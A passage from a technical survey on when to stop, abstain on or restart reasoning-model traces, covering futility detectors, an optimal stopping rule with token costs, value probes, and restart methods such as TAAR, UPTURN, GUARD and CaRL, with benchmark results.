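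| Detector, set to catch 80% of failures | Successful traces flagged | Correct stops if 30% fail | Correct stops if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.93 (the example) | 10% | 77% | 30% |
| AUROC 0.81 (end of trace) | 34% | 50% | 11% |
| AUROC 0.72 (middle of trace) | 51% | 40% | 8% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If false alarms were limited to 5% of successful traces, the 0.81 detector would catch about a third of failures. If one trace in twenty fails, 27% of its stops would be correct. Results from difficult contest problems can therefore greatly overstate how useful a detector would be in everyday use, where a capable model fails less often.

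Live monitoring also gives the detector several chances to be wrong about the same trace. If the detector made ten independent checks, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, it would stop 26% of the traces that would have succeeded. Checks on the same trace are rarely independent, so the real figure would usually be lower, but still higher than 3%.

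## When is stopping better than continuing?

Stopping is better when giving up is worth more than the expected reward from continuing, minus a penalty for the extra tokens. This can be true even when the prefix is recoverable. Davidov and colleagues turned the comparison into a simple rule and proved several results about it. However, their objective doesn't penalize token use, and without that penalty a perfectly informed system would never gain by stopping before the end.

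### What is giving up worth?

In one formulation, a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward *r*, which is above 0 and at most 1. As the reasoning model writes, the software tracks the continuation value V, which is the expected reward from continuing, and stops generation as soon as V falls below *r*.

The reward *r* is the value of what happens after stopping, such as passing the problem to a human expert or a more capable model. Suppose the fallback is a stronger model that is right 90% of the time and whose fee is worth 0.3 of a correct answer. Then *r* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the software should stop any trace with less than a 60% chance of success.

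The harm done by wrong answers also affects *r*. Any three scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention convert to this scale:

*r* = (abstention − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

In their Countdown study, Guan and colleagues trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which gives *r* = 0.5. If the reward for a wrong answer were −4 instead of −1, *r* would be 0.8, and stopping would make sense even for a trace with a 75% chance of success.

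### How much does the rule gain?

Let α be the share of traces that the software stops, and let *q* be the share of those traces that would have ended in a correct answer. Each stop replaces an average reward of *q* with a reward of *r*, so compared with letting every trace finish:

gain = α · (*r* − *q*)

This follows from a step in one of the paper's proofs and holds for any stopping rule. If the software can compute V exactly, it stops only where V is below *r*, so *q* must also be below *r* and the gain can't be negative. Davidov and colleagues prove this in Proposition 4.2, which their remark on unrecoverable paths accompanies. The gain is positive if the model can reach a prefix with a value below *r*. This rule also never earns less than *r*, the reward for abstaining on everything.

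Almost any model that makes mistakes meets the condition for a positive gain, because V is essentially zero once the model has written a wrong final answer and has only the end marker left to generate. Stopping that late saves no computation, but it replaces the wrong answer with the fallback.

Another result limits how large the gain can be (Proposition 4.9). Suppose a single token can change V by at most *L*, and the rule stops a share α₁ of traces before the model has written anything. Then:

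gain ≤ α₁ · *r* + (α − α₁) · *L*

The second term is small when *L* is small. A trace that the rule stops midway had a value of at least *r* one token earlier, so its value at the stop is at most *L* below *r*. If *r* is 0.3, *L* is 0.02, and the rule stops 10% of traces at the start and another 30% midway, the gain is at most 0.036.

When V declines slowly, the rule stops generation when stopping and continuing are worth almost the same. Sudden drops in V, such as the larger cliffs that Ko and colleagues measured, allow larger gains. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *L* can be as high as 1, and the bound is then not very informative.

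### Is it worth looking again?

The rule compares *r* with V, but V is calculated as if the model will run to the end whatever happens. Software that continues now can still stop later, so V understates the value of continuing.

Suppose *r* is 0.3 and the current value is 0.2. At the next check, the value will be 0.8 with probability 0.2, or 0.05 with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.2, as it must be. The rule stops immediately and earns 0.30. If the software instead looks once more, continues from the good prefix and stops at the bad one, it earns:

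0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.40

Stopping (0.30) was better than running to the end (0.20), even though the trace still had a real chance of success. Waiting for one more check was better than either, before accounting for token use.

Davidov and colleagues account for this possibility when they compare their rule with a single check at a fixed position *k* (Proposition 4.4). The fixed check can do better by at most the "recovery surplus":

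surplus = average of (V at position *k* − *r*), counting only traces that fell below *r* earlier and are above it again at *k*

In the example, one trace in five recovers and ends up 0.5 above *r*, so the surplus is 0.10. This accounts for the whole difference between 0.40 and 0.30. A check made before the model has written anything has no earlier stops to compare with, so its surplus is zero. The rule therefore does at least as well as deciding from the problem alone, provided both use exact values (Corollary 4.5).

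The surplus also disappears if a prefix that has fallen below *r* can never be above it at position *k* (Corollary 4.6). If the next values in the example were 0.28 and 0.18, with the same probabilities, the average would still be 0.2. But the software would stop at either prefix, so looking once more would yield 0.30, the same as stopping immediately.

Optimal stopping theory has a related result. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls a problem monotone if, once stopping now is better than taking one more step and then stopping, that remains true at every later step, whatever happens. In such problems, a rule that looks only one step ahead is optimal.

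### Where unrecoverability matters

How much waiting can add depends on V. A later value *v* above *r* exceeds it by at most *v* · (1 − *r*), and later values average out to V. Waiting can therefore add at most V · (1 − *r*) to the reward for stopping now:

| Current value V | Most that waiting can add if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 |

Stopping can be worthwhile at any prefix value below *r*, but the case for stopping immediately is strongest when the prefix is close to unrecoverable. Waiting gains almost nothing at a value of 0.01, but it may gain a good deal at 0.2.

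Some traces recover from low success rates. In the AIME trace described earlier, the success rate rose from 0.16 to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait". With *r* at 0.3, the rule would have ended that trace at its low point. Stopping there would still have been better than running unconditionally to the end, because most continuations from such a prefix fail. It is unclear whether a later check that uses little compute could have identified the few that recover.

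Waiting adds the most if the software waits until the answer is complete. Just before the end marker, V is either 1 or 0, so software that knows V can keep every correct answer and withhold every wrong one. From a prefix with value V, this earns:

V + (1 − V) · *r*

In the example, the expression equals 0.44, compared with 0.40 for one more look and 0.30 for stopping now. It is never below *r*, for any V. So when tokens are free and V is exact, stopping early can't beat finishing the trace and discarding it if the answer is wrong.

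The example also reveals a mistake in the paper's appendix. Davidov and colleagues derive a condition that any optimal policy must satisfy, which compares *r* with the value of continuing while keeping the option to stop later. They argue that their rule satisfies this condition. In the example it doesn't, because the rule stops even though continuing with that option is worth at least 0.40. Their argument assigns later prefixes a value of zero because generation has stopped, but the condition uses the value those prefixes would have if generation continued. The results on improvement and on fixed checks don't rely on this step.

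### Why an optimal model leaves no surplus

If the underlying model is optimal, meaning that no other model would earn a higher expected reward, the rule is optimal among all policies that can abstain (Proposition 4.7). The value of a prefix under an optimal model equals the best reward still reachable. The model assigns probability only to continuations that lead to that reward, so the value stays the same from one token to the next.

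If a model's V never changes and is below *r*, it will stay below *r* however long the software waits, so there is no recovery surplus and nothing to gain by delaying the stop.

This result describes a case in which abstention hardly matters. If a problem has a correct answer that fits within the token limit, an optimal model always finds it, so V is 1 from the start and the rule never stops generation. The rule would stop generation only on problems for which no acceptable answer fits within the limit.

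Real models are far from this. Their values fall when they choose a worse continuation than one that was available, and rise when they correct themselves. These are the models for which stopping is useful, but waiting can also be better for them than following the rule.

### Adding a price per token

Long traces take time and computation, so a complete stopping rule has to account for their length. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) does this for early exit by scoring an attempt as the accuracy of its answer minus λ times the number of tokens, where λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point to offset the penalty.

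The same method works for abstention. Let W(*s*) be the most that the software can still expect to earn from prefix *s*, counting only future token costs. If the next check comes after *n* more tokens, at prefix *s′*:

W(*s*) = max { *r*, average of W(*s′*) − λ · *n* }

The software should stop when *r* is at least as large as the second term. If it can also ask the model for its current answer, the chance that this answer is right becomes a third term in the maximum, and the rule then covers both futility stopping and early exit. Tokens already written don't appear in the rule, because stopping can't recover the compute used to generate them. Even after 20,000 tokens, the software should continue if the next 2,000 are worth the compute.

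To see how the price affects the decision, suppose the next check in the example comes after 2,000 tokens, and finishing the trace from there takes another 8,000. "Check once" means stopping the 0.05 prefix and letting the 0.8 prefix finish. "Check at the end" means generating the whole trace and withholding the answer if it is wrong.

| Price per token | Stop now | Check once after 2,000 tokens | Check at the end |
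|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.00001 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 0.00005 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.06 |

Each of the three choices is best at one of these penalties per token. The single check uses 3,600 tokens on average, because only one trace in five continues past it. It therefore beats stopping now when the penalty is below about 0.000028 per token.

A rough test needs only V and *r*. Waiting can add at most V · (1 − *r*), so it can be worthwhile only if the expected number of extra tokens is below V · (1 − *r*) / λ. With *r* = 0.3 and λ = 0.00001, that limit is 7,000 tokens for a prefix with V = 0.1 and 700 tokens for one with V = 0.01.

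One could also subtract from V a penalty for the compute needed to finish the trace, and stop when the result is below *r*. This rule never continues when it should stop, but it sometimes stops too soon, because the penalty covers the full remaining trace even when a check a little later would stop most of the traces that are going to fail.

### Two prefixes with the same value

If each token carries a penalty, no threshold on V alone is an optimal stopping rule. For example, let two prefixes each have a V of 0.2 and about 10,000 tokens left, with *r* at 0.3 and a penalty of 0.00002 per token. After the first prefix, the model is about to test its main assumption, and the result will show within 100 tokens whether the trace will succeed. After the second, there is no further evidence of whether the trace will succeed until the end. Continuing is better in the first case because the model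 can still stop early if the test fails, while stopping immediately is better in the second.

Continuing from the first prefix uses about 2,100 tokens on average, since the software can drop the 80% of traces that fail the test. That is worth about 0.40 after accounting for token use, so continuing is better. Continuing from the second uses the full 10,000 tokens and is worth about 0.24, so stopping is better. The two prefixes differ only in how soon the software can detect the outcome.

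Ehab and colleagues prove a similar result for early-exit rules that stop when the current answer is likely enough to be correct. They construct two prefixes whose current answers are equally likely to be wrong. One extra token after the first prefix makes the answer correct, while many more tokens after the second lead only to a wrong answer. A rule that uses only the current answer must treat both prefixes alike, and its reward can be smaller than the best possible reward by an arbitrarily large factor. The continuation value V is 1 for the first prefix and 0 for the second, so it is the better quantity for futility stopping, though it still isn't enough to decide when to check again.

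There is some experimental support for using more than one prediction. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, trained a probe on two reasoning models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, to predict four things at each checkpoint:

- whether the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now
- whether it would be correct at the natural end of the trace
- whether it would be correct at any later checkpoint
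- whether the current answer matches the final one

The second of these is the continuation value. Adding the third and fourth predictions improved stopping decisions beyond what the first two allowed.

These predictions don't depend on the token price, so Ni and colleagues could train the probe once and fit a small stopping rule for each price. Keeping the probe separate from the stopping rule would also suit abstention, since *r* and λ can differ between users while the model's chance of success stays the same. Ni and colleagues tested only early exit, in which the software always returns an answer.

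Estimates of the compute saved by stopping early should subtract the compute used to check whether to stop. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* counts the compute that early-exit rules use to generate each provisional answer, and to reprocess the earlier text when the serving software has not kept it in memory. A probe that reads activations the model has already computed avoids most of this extra work.

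### Estimating the value with a probe

Davidov and colleagues estimate V with a small neural network of two layers. It reads the activations from the model's last layer at each token and outputs a probability of success. As with the confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues, every position in a finished solution gets the same label, and training minimizes the cross-entropy:

loss = −*y* · log(V̂) − (1 − *y*) · log(1 − V̂)

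Here *y* is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and V̂ is the probe's estimate. The researchers prove that this training recovers V exactly if the probe can represent it. Earlier results on correctness probes showed that this condition is hard to meet in practice.

Running the probe at every token adds almost nothing to the cost of generation. Training it took roughly 10 to 40 hours.

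In most of the experiments, the researchers chose what share of problems to abstain on, instead of choosing *r* and using it as the threshold. They set the threshold on a held-out sample so that the estimate would fall below it at some point in that share of traces. On new problems from the same set, the actual share was within about 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

With this approach, only the order of the estimates matters. Squaring every estimate changes the threshold but not which traces the software stops. The probe can therefore perform well even if traces it rates at 0.3 succeed half the time. Using the known value of a fallback as the threshold requires accurate probabilities, and the researchers found that their probe's estimates were somewhat miscalibrated.

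### Results on two sets of mathematics problems

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). The researchers compared their rule with three alternatives: a similar probe that decides at a single position, a prompt asking the model whether it could answer the question correctly, and fine-tuning the model to signal that it should abstain. Each alternative made its decision either before the model wrote anything or at a fixed token (token 20 on GSM8K and token 100 on OlympiadBench).

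The largest differences came on OlympiadBench when the software abstained on 90% of problems:

| Accuracy on the problems answered | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Best method deciding from the problem alone | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Best method deciding at token 100 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Stopping rule with the value probe | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Both models already answered almost 90% of GSM8K problems correctly. The rule raised accuracy to 0.92 at an abstention rate of 10% and to 0.99 at 90%. It beat every alternative at every abstention rate on both sets of problems.

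The rule saves fewer tokens than a probe that uses only the problem, because that probe rejects problems before the model generates any tokens. The rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as the probe at 10% abstention, and 92% to 95% as many at 90% abstention. On average, the rule stopped a trace in the first half of the solution even at low abstention rates, and within the first 15% at the highest.

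The probe also tolerated some error. When the researchers added random noise as large as the normal spread between traces, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only one or two points. With twice as much noise, it fell by seven to nine. Accuracy on OlympiadBench was more sensitive to noise. A probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, so the ranking of traces carries over between these two benchmarks, but a threshold may not. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, early-exit rules set on one benchmark and used on another lost more correct answers than allowed in 18 of 44 pairs.

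### Would stopping that often be worthwhile?

At an abstention rate of 90%, the software answers one problem in ten. Out of 100 OlympiadBench problems, Qwen gives about 9 correct answers under the rule, compared with 43 if it answers everything. The value of *r* determines whether that is an improvement.

The formula for the gain gives the break-even point, because stopping pays on average only if *r* is larger than *q*, the share of stopped traces that would have succeeded. That share follows from the accuracy with and without abstention:

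| At 90% abstention | Stopped traces that would have succeeded |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini on OlympiadBench | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OlympiadBench | 38% |
| Phi-3-mini on GSM8K | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K | 87% |

For Phi-3 on competition problems, abstaining this often is better than answering everything if the fallback is worth more than about 0.11, as most useful fallbacks would be. For either model on grade-school problems, the fallback has to be worth about 0.87, so abstaining to reach 99% accuracy there makes sense only if the fallback is near-perfect or wrong answers are very harmful. These thresholds ignore the value of the saved tokens, which would lower them somewhat.

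Davidov and colleagues also estimated the reward directly. They converted each threshold on the probe's estimate into an actual success rate and used that rate as *r*. On this measure, the rule again did better than the alternatives at the same *r*. But this *r* is based on the model's own success rates, not on how useful a real fallback would be, so the result is mainly further evidence that the probe ranks traces well.

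### When did the rule stop?

On GSM8K, the rule seems to stop traces too early to be detecting a solution path going wrong. At abstention rates of 60% to 80%, it stopped them after an average of 16 to 34 tokens. The median was 9 to 14 tokens, by which point a model has usually done little more than begin to restate the problem.

These early stops were probably not well targeted. At 70% abstention, the best method that decided at token 20 left Phi-3 with an accuracy of 0.871 on the problems it answered, no better than its ordinary 0.87. The value probe's rule reached 0.975. If a probe trained for token 20 could hardly tell good traces from bad ones, the stops around that point can't explain much of the improvement. A smaller number of later stops, made when errors were easier to detect, could explain most of it. The early stops would then provide most of the token savings but discard many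 traces that would have succeeded.

The experiments didn't compare the rule with a policy that waits for the complete solution and then decides whether to withhold it. That policy would always do at least as well as the rule if the values were exact and there were no penalty for using tokens, and with a probe it would have the most text to judge from. Testing it would show how much accuracy the rule sacrifices to save tokens.

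The theorems assume that the software uses the true value of V. If it uses an estimate, the guarantee of never doing worse no longer holds, because the software can stop traces whose true value is above *r*. Checking at every token makes such errors more likely, as with any detector that monitors a live trace. The gain formula still applies, so a user can check a deployed rule by letting a random sample of stopped traces run to the end and comparing their success rate with *r*.

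### From short solutions to long traces

Neither model writes long traces, so the results don't show how the rule would perform on the self-correction and repeated checking that long traces contain. In a long trace, the probe has more chances to raise a false alarm, and the model has more room to recover after a low estimate. A correct stop is also more valuable because more text remains to be generated.

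Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, tested a different rule for giving up on models that do write long traces, including Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Their software monitors a signal such as the model's confidence in its provisional answer. Since this confidence is often low at the start of a hard problem, they use a minimum that rises with the number of tokens written:

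minimum = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(ω − *sB*)))

Here ω is the number of tokens generated so far and *B* is the token budget. The minimum rises from *l* to *u* along an S-shaped curve, where *c* controls how steep the rise is and *s* controls where in the budget it happens. A model can begin with little confidence, but its confidence has to keep up with the minimum as it rises. The minimum rises because low confidence late in the budget is stronger evidence of failure than low confidence early on, not to penalize the model for tokens it has already used.

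Wang and colleagues ask the user for a limit on the damage from premature stops instead of *r*. They measure the damage from a stop as the share of the remaining checkpoints at which the model's provisional answer would have been correct, and they choose the curve using a sample of problems with known answers. With 50 such problems and a correction for the small sample, the damage on new AIME problems stayed below the limit, but it often exceeded the limit without the correction. A curve chosen on short traces was also less reliable on longer ones.

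They then varied the share of problems that Qwen3-8B could solve. When three in four were solvable, the rule for giving up added little to ordinary early exit. When half or fewer were solvable, it clearly reduced token use at similar accuracy, because many traces would never have reached the confidence needed for early exit and would have run to the token limit.

In this comparison, an abandoned problem counted as a wrong answer, so *r* was zero. Davidov and colleagues' rule would never stop generation in that case, since V can't fall below zero. The whole benefit came from saving tokens on traces that were unlikely to succeed.

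## What should follow a stop: a restart, a return to an earlier step, or no answer?

After stopping a trace, software can start the problem again, go back to an earlier step, switch to another method or model, or give no answer. In the main test of going back, resuming from just before an error rescued fewer than one in five failed traces. Several methods that redirect a trace have larger reported gains, but much of their benefit comes from producing an answer before the token limit.

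### Matching the response to the failure

A near miss is largely bad luck, so a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding. In a PIT, the text before the wrong turn may be worth keeping. If a model confidently makes the same mistake each time, another attempt will probably repeat it, and a different method or model is more promising. In a capability gap, more attempts by the same model are mostly wasted, so the software should pass the problem on or abstain.

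A fresh attempt succeeds with probability V(problem), the continuation value at the start, and going back to prefix *s* succeeds with probability V(*s*). Going back therefore gives the better chance only if V(*s*) is higher than V(problem). In the invented trace that illustrated the PIT step, the success rate was 0.63 at the start and 0.25 at the last recoverable step. Restarting would be about two and a half times as likely to succeed as going back to that step, though going back would need fewer new tokens.

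### Cutting before the error

Chen and colleagues used their labels of wrong commitments to build a restart method called TAAR (Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 3,661 labelled traces to make two predictions from a problem and a full or partial trace. One is the paragraph where the wrong commitment begins. The other is the trace's escape probability, its chance of recovering from that error. TAAR then chooses between three responses:

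- If the predicted escape probability is at least 0.6, it leaves the trace alone.
- If the prediction is between 0.1 and 0.6, it deletes everything from the predicted paragraph onward, and the model continues at its usual temperature of 0.7.
- If the prediction is 0.1 or less, it makes the same cut but raises the temperature to 1.0 or adds a passage telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

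The position of the cut made a clear difference to how many continuations succeeded:

| Model | Cut before the predicted error | Cut after it, where the model questioned its work | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

This comparison is good evidence that removing the error helps. It doesn't include fresh attempts at the same problems, so it can't show that keeping the earlier text also helps.

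The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. The next table gives the average over five sets of contest and science problems, with four attempts per problem.

| Model | Fresh attempts | With TAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The contests are small, so differences of one or two points could be chance. Still, TAAR may help stronger models less because, as Chen and colleagues point out, large models fall into fewer traps and a 4-billion-parameter model struggles to find the ones that remain. That model detected 98.9% of the labelled wrong commitments in the smallest model's traces, but only 55.6% in GPT-OSS-120B's.

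Deciding whether to cut a trace affected accuracy more than deciding where to cut it. On the four problem sets in this comparison, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.5% without intervention and 73.9% with TAAR. Replacing the predicted position with a fixed cut three-quarters of the way through still gave 73.1%. Cutting at every detected error, whatever the escape probability, lowered accuracy to 69.1%, because many of those traces would have succeeded anyway.

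TAAR can also detect a wrong commitment from a partial trace. With only the first fifth of the text, its AUROC was above 0.7 for all four models, and it stopped improving at about half the text. Some of this signal probably comes from problem difficulty, because the judge marked wrong commitments in a larger share of traces on problems that fewer models solved.

### Why do most traces still fail?

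Even with the best cut in the first table, more than four in five continuations failed, partly because TAAR often cuts in the wrong place. It identified the exact paragraph in 29.1% of the traces where it detected an error, and came within three paragraphs in 55.3%. It found the exact paragraph only 9.7% of the time when the error lay more than 20 paragraphs before the end of the text it was given, as early mistakes in long traces usually do.

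Placing the cut more accurately would probably not solve the problem. Even when a much stronger model placed it, only about a fifth of the failed traces in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* were locally recoverable. In some of the others, the model may have repeated the mistake, or the kept text may have led to a new one.

### When a restart breaks a correct answer

No detector flags only failing traces, so some restarts replace an answer that was right. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let π be the share of flagged traces that are wrong, *R* the share of those that a retry repairs, and *D* the share of flagged correct traces that a retry breaks. Then:

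change in correct answers per flagged trace = π*R* − (1 − π)*D*

This is positive only if π is greater than *D* / (*R* + *D*), so a lower repair rate requires a more precise detector.

Hegde measured these rates for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old model that solved only 27.8% of a set of grade-school problems at the first attempt. Chen and colleagues published counts for TAAR on GPT-OSS-20B, with 16 attempts per problem, from which the same rates follow:

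| | LLaMA-2-7B-chat, retry | GPT-OSS-20B, TAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged traces | 540 | 1,647 |
| Wrong traces repaired | 58 of 473 (12%) | 136 of about 1,220 (11%) |
| Correct traces broken | 50 of 67 (75%) | 78 of about 427 (18%) |
| Share of flags that must be right | 86% | 62% |
| Share that were right | 88% | 74% |
| Net gain in correct answers | 8 | 58 |

The repair rates are almost the same, although the models and problems are very different. TAAR did better because GPT-OSS-20B usually solved a problem again if it had solved it once. Under the earlier stopping rule, the restart had a value of 0.29, the share of flagged traces that were correct afterward, and the traces it replaced had a value of 0.26. A fallback this weak justifies stopping only when a trace is already unlikely to succeed.

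For LLaMA-2, Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would let the model answer about 66 more of the 1,319 questions correctly. Doubling the repair rate would give the same gain. Hegde attributes the low repair rate to a shortage of repairable failures, since at most 16% had a correct beginning followed by a false equation. But the share with useful beginnings could be higher. Two-thirds of the failures contained no false equation, mostly because the model carried out a wrong plan correctly or misread the question, and some of those could also have started with valid steps.

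Software can avoid some of the damage by keeping the original answer and choosing between it and the second one. Hegde tried this with a test that changes a number in the question and checks whether the model's answer to the changed question matches the method in its trace. Choosing this way raised the gain from 8 questions to 15, which was still not statistically significant.

Voting over many attempts is simpler than restarting with TAAR and raised accuracy more. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 16 attempts, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 68.0% per attempt, but taking the most common answer gave 78.9%. Applying TAAR before the vote raised this to 80.6%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, voting raised accuracy from 49.2% to 57.3%, and TAAR added another three points.

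### When the model prefers the wrong token

Voting fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. Islah and colleagues studied what helps in that situation. They tested small models, mostly versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on code, grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science. They collected 1,423 cases in which a model had failed a problem at least once in ten attempts, and compared retrying with four other interventions. One raised the temperature at a single point in the trace. The other three mixed the model's predictions with those of the version it was trained from, at a point chosen by a detector, at a random point, or at every token.

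Retrying was enough in 43% of cases. In 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and another intervention did better by at least five points. In the remaining 20%, none of the interventions tried worked.

To see why resampling can leave a mistake in place, take two candidate tokens with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, which the model converts into probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. At temperature *T*:

log(*p*₁ / *p*₂) = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*

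Changing the temperature widens or narrows the gap between two tokens' probabilities, but the more likely token always stays more likely. If a model gives a wrong token a probability of 95% and the right one 5%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the right token's probability to only 19%.

A retry can still draw the less likely token. If that token has a 5% probability, ten attempts have a 40% chance of drawing it at least once, but a vote over those attempts would almost always return the wrong answer. At 0.1%, ten attempts are unlikely to draw it even once. The same choice may also recur several times in a trace, and the retry would then have to draw the less likely token each time.

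Mixing in another model's scores can reverse the order. Suppose the trained model favours the wrong token by a score difference of Δ₁, and the earlier version favours the right one by Δ₂. If the trained model has weight α in the mixture, the right token comes out ahead when:

α < Δ₂ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

Islah and colleagues used a weight of 0.7. To overturn a preference of 95% to 5%, the earlier version would have to give the right token more than 960 times the probability of the wrong one. With a threshold that high, it is unsurprising that only a minority of the rescued problems met the condition at the detected point. At most of the points where the researchers intervened, both versions ranked the same token first, and for the Qwen3 models a random point worked slightly better than a detected one. Many of the rescues may simply have come from drawing a different continuation.

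The 37% is also likely to be too high. A problem entered this group if any of four interventions beat retrying. With few attempts at each, at least one will often do so by chance, even if all five methods are equally good. The same selection affects the results of the paper's rule for choosing an intervention from the token probabilities of failed traces. The rule did 12.2 percentage points better than retrying within this group and 7.2 points worse on the other problems. Overall, it succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 37.2% for retrying.

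There is a sound argument that resampling will not fix a confident error, but no good way yet to tell from a failed trace which remedy to use. Handing the problem to a stronger model is more straightforward. This worked well when QwQ-32B took over a much smaller model's edited traces, although QwQ-32B could already solve those problems.

### Redirecting the model with a new message

UPTURN, a method from Jeon and colleagues, keeps the beginning of a failed trace, as TAAR does, but then adds an instruction as if the user had sent it. A small classifier first flags traces that are probably wrong or have no answer. A second small network chooses a paragraph break at which to cut. The software then ends the model's turn, adds the message "Resolve this concisely." and lets the model respond.

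To train the network that chooses the cut, the researchers tried eight cuts in each failed trace and sampled eight continuations from each cut. They rewarded cuts that led to more correct answers than the others in the same trace. This is a more direct target than TAAR's, because the best place to restart may not be just before the error.

Across four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. The method also solved problems that fresh attempts did not, producing at least one correct answer for 71.3% of problems with 16 attempts and at most one correction each, compared with 53.5% for 32 fresh attempts. Inserting the same instruction into the model's own reasoning made little difference. In one failed attempt, Qwen3-4B kept rechecking its work after the text was inserted into its reasoning, but reached the right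 answer when the text came as a user message.

These results used the tight 8,192-token limit described earlier. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B averaged about 7,700 tokens per attempt, so most attempts must have ended at or near the limit. A request for a concise solution helps such an attempt finish, whether or not it contained a mistake. For the DeepSeek model, the software also skipped the reasoning stage of the new turn, which saved more tokens. Even an empty user message raised accuracy.

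When Jeon and colleagues doubled the limit, UPTURN's gain for the two smaller Qwen3 models fell from at least 14 points to about 5. At three times the limit, that gain disappeared, while the DeepSeek model kept a gain of 7 points. They did not retrain the network for the longer limits, which may have reduced the gains. But the pattern suggests that UPTURN mainly helps traces that are close to the limit. Under the original limit, the learned cut also beat a random cut, a cut at the start and a fresh attempt.

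### Trying several continuations at once

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics* introduces GUARD, a method that intervenes while the model is still writing. The paper found that uncertainty tends to jump where an error begins, so GUARD checks the entropy of the next token at the start of each new paragraph. If it is higher than 90% of the values so far in the trace, the model writes three short continuations of up to 200 tokens. One continues normally, one starts with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

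GUARD also forces the model to answer when a trace nears its 10,000-token limit. Once the trace has used 80% of those tokens, the next "Wait" triggers the marker that ends the reasoning.

Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 59.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 61.8% to 71.3% for QwQ-32B. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the end-of-budget rule reduced accuracy to 53.0%, less than two points above the unmodified model. Removing any one of the three continuations reduced it by less, between 2.7 and 5.5 points. The branching seems to contribute something, but much of the gain depends on early exit, making the model answer before it reaches the limit.

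Choosing the continuation with the lowest entropy also favours confident text, whether or not it is correct. If the model assigns high probability to a wrong step, GUARD may never branch there, and if it does branch, it may well keep the wrong continuation.

### Training a model to decline

When no restart is likely to work, the only option left is to give no answer. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to make this choice themselves, with Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning (CaRL). CaRL uses the rewards described earlier, which score a refusal halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one.

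Rewards alone were not enough to teach the 8-billion-parameter model to refuse, because it refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusals. After training with these rewards, it still gave a wrong answer rather than refusing on 99% of the puzzles it failed to solve. CaRL therefore creates refusals from the model's own wrong attempts. It keeps the reasoning from each attempt and replaces the final answer with an apology and a short summary of what the model tried. The model then trains on both versions, with a reward of −1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the refusal.

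The researchers trained the models on Countdown and tested them on new Countdown puzzles and on Sudoku. The table shows the share of all puzzles that each model answered correctly or wrongly, with refusals making up the rest. (The shares of wrong answers follow from other rates in the paper.)

| | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7% | 61.0% | 26% | 3% |
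| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3% | 67.3% | 29% | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9% | 46.3% | 47% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8% | 44.9% | 40% | 20% |

On Countdown, the share of unsolved puzzles that received a wrong answer instead of a refusal fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the larger, with no overall drop in correct answers. On Sudoku, the larger model gave about 6 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 puzzles. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, which is how the rewards are set, but it has no benefit if a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal.

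The refusals also carried over to other subjects. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of the questions, while its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Declining the same number at random would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points. On AIME 2024, the model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

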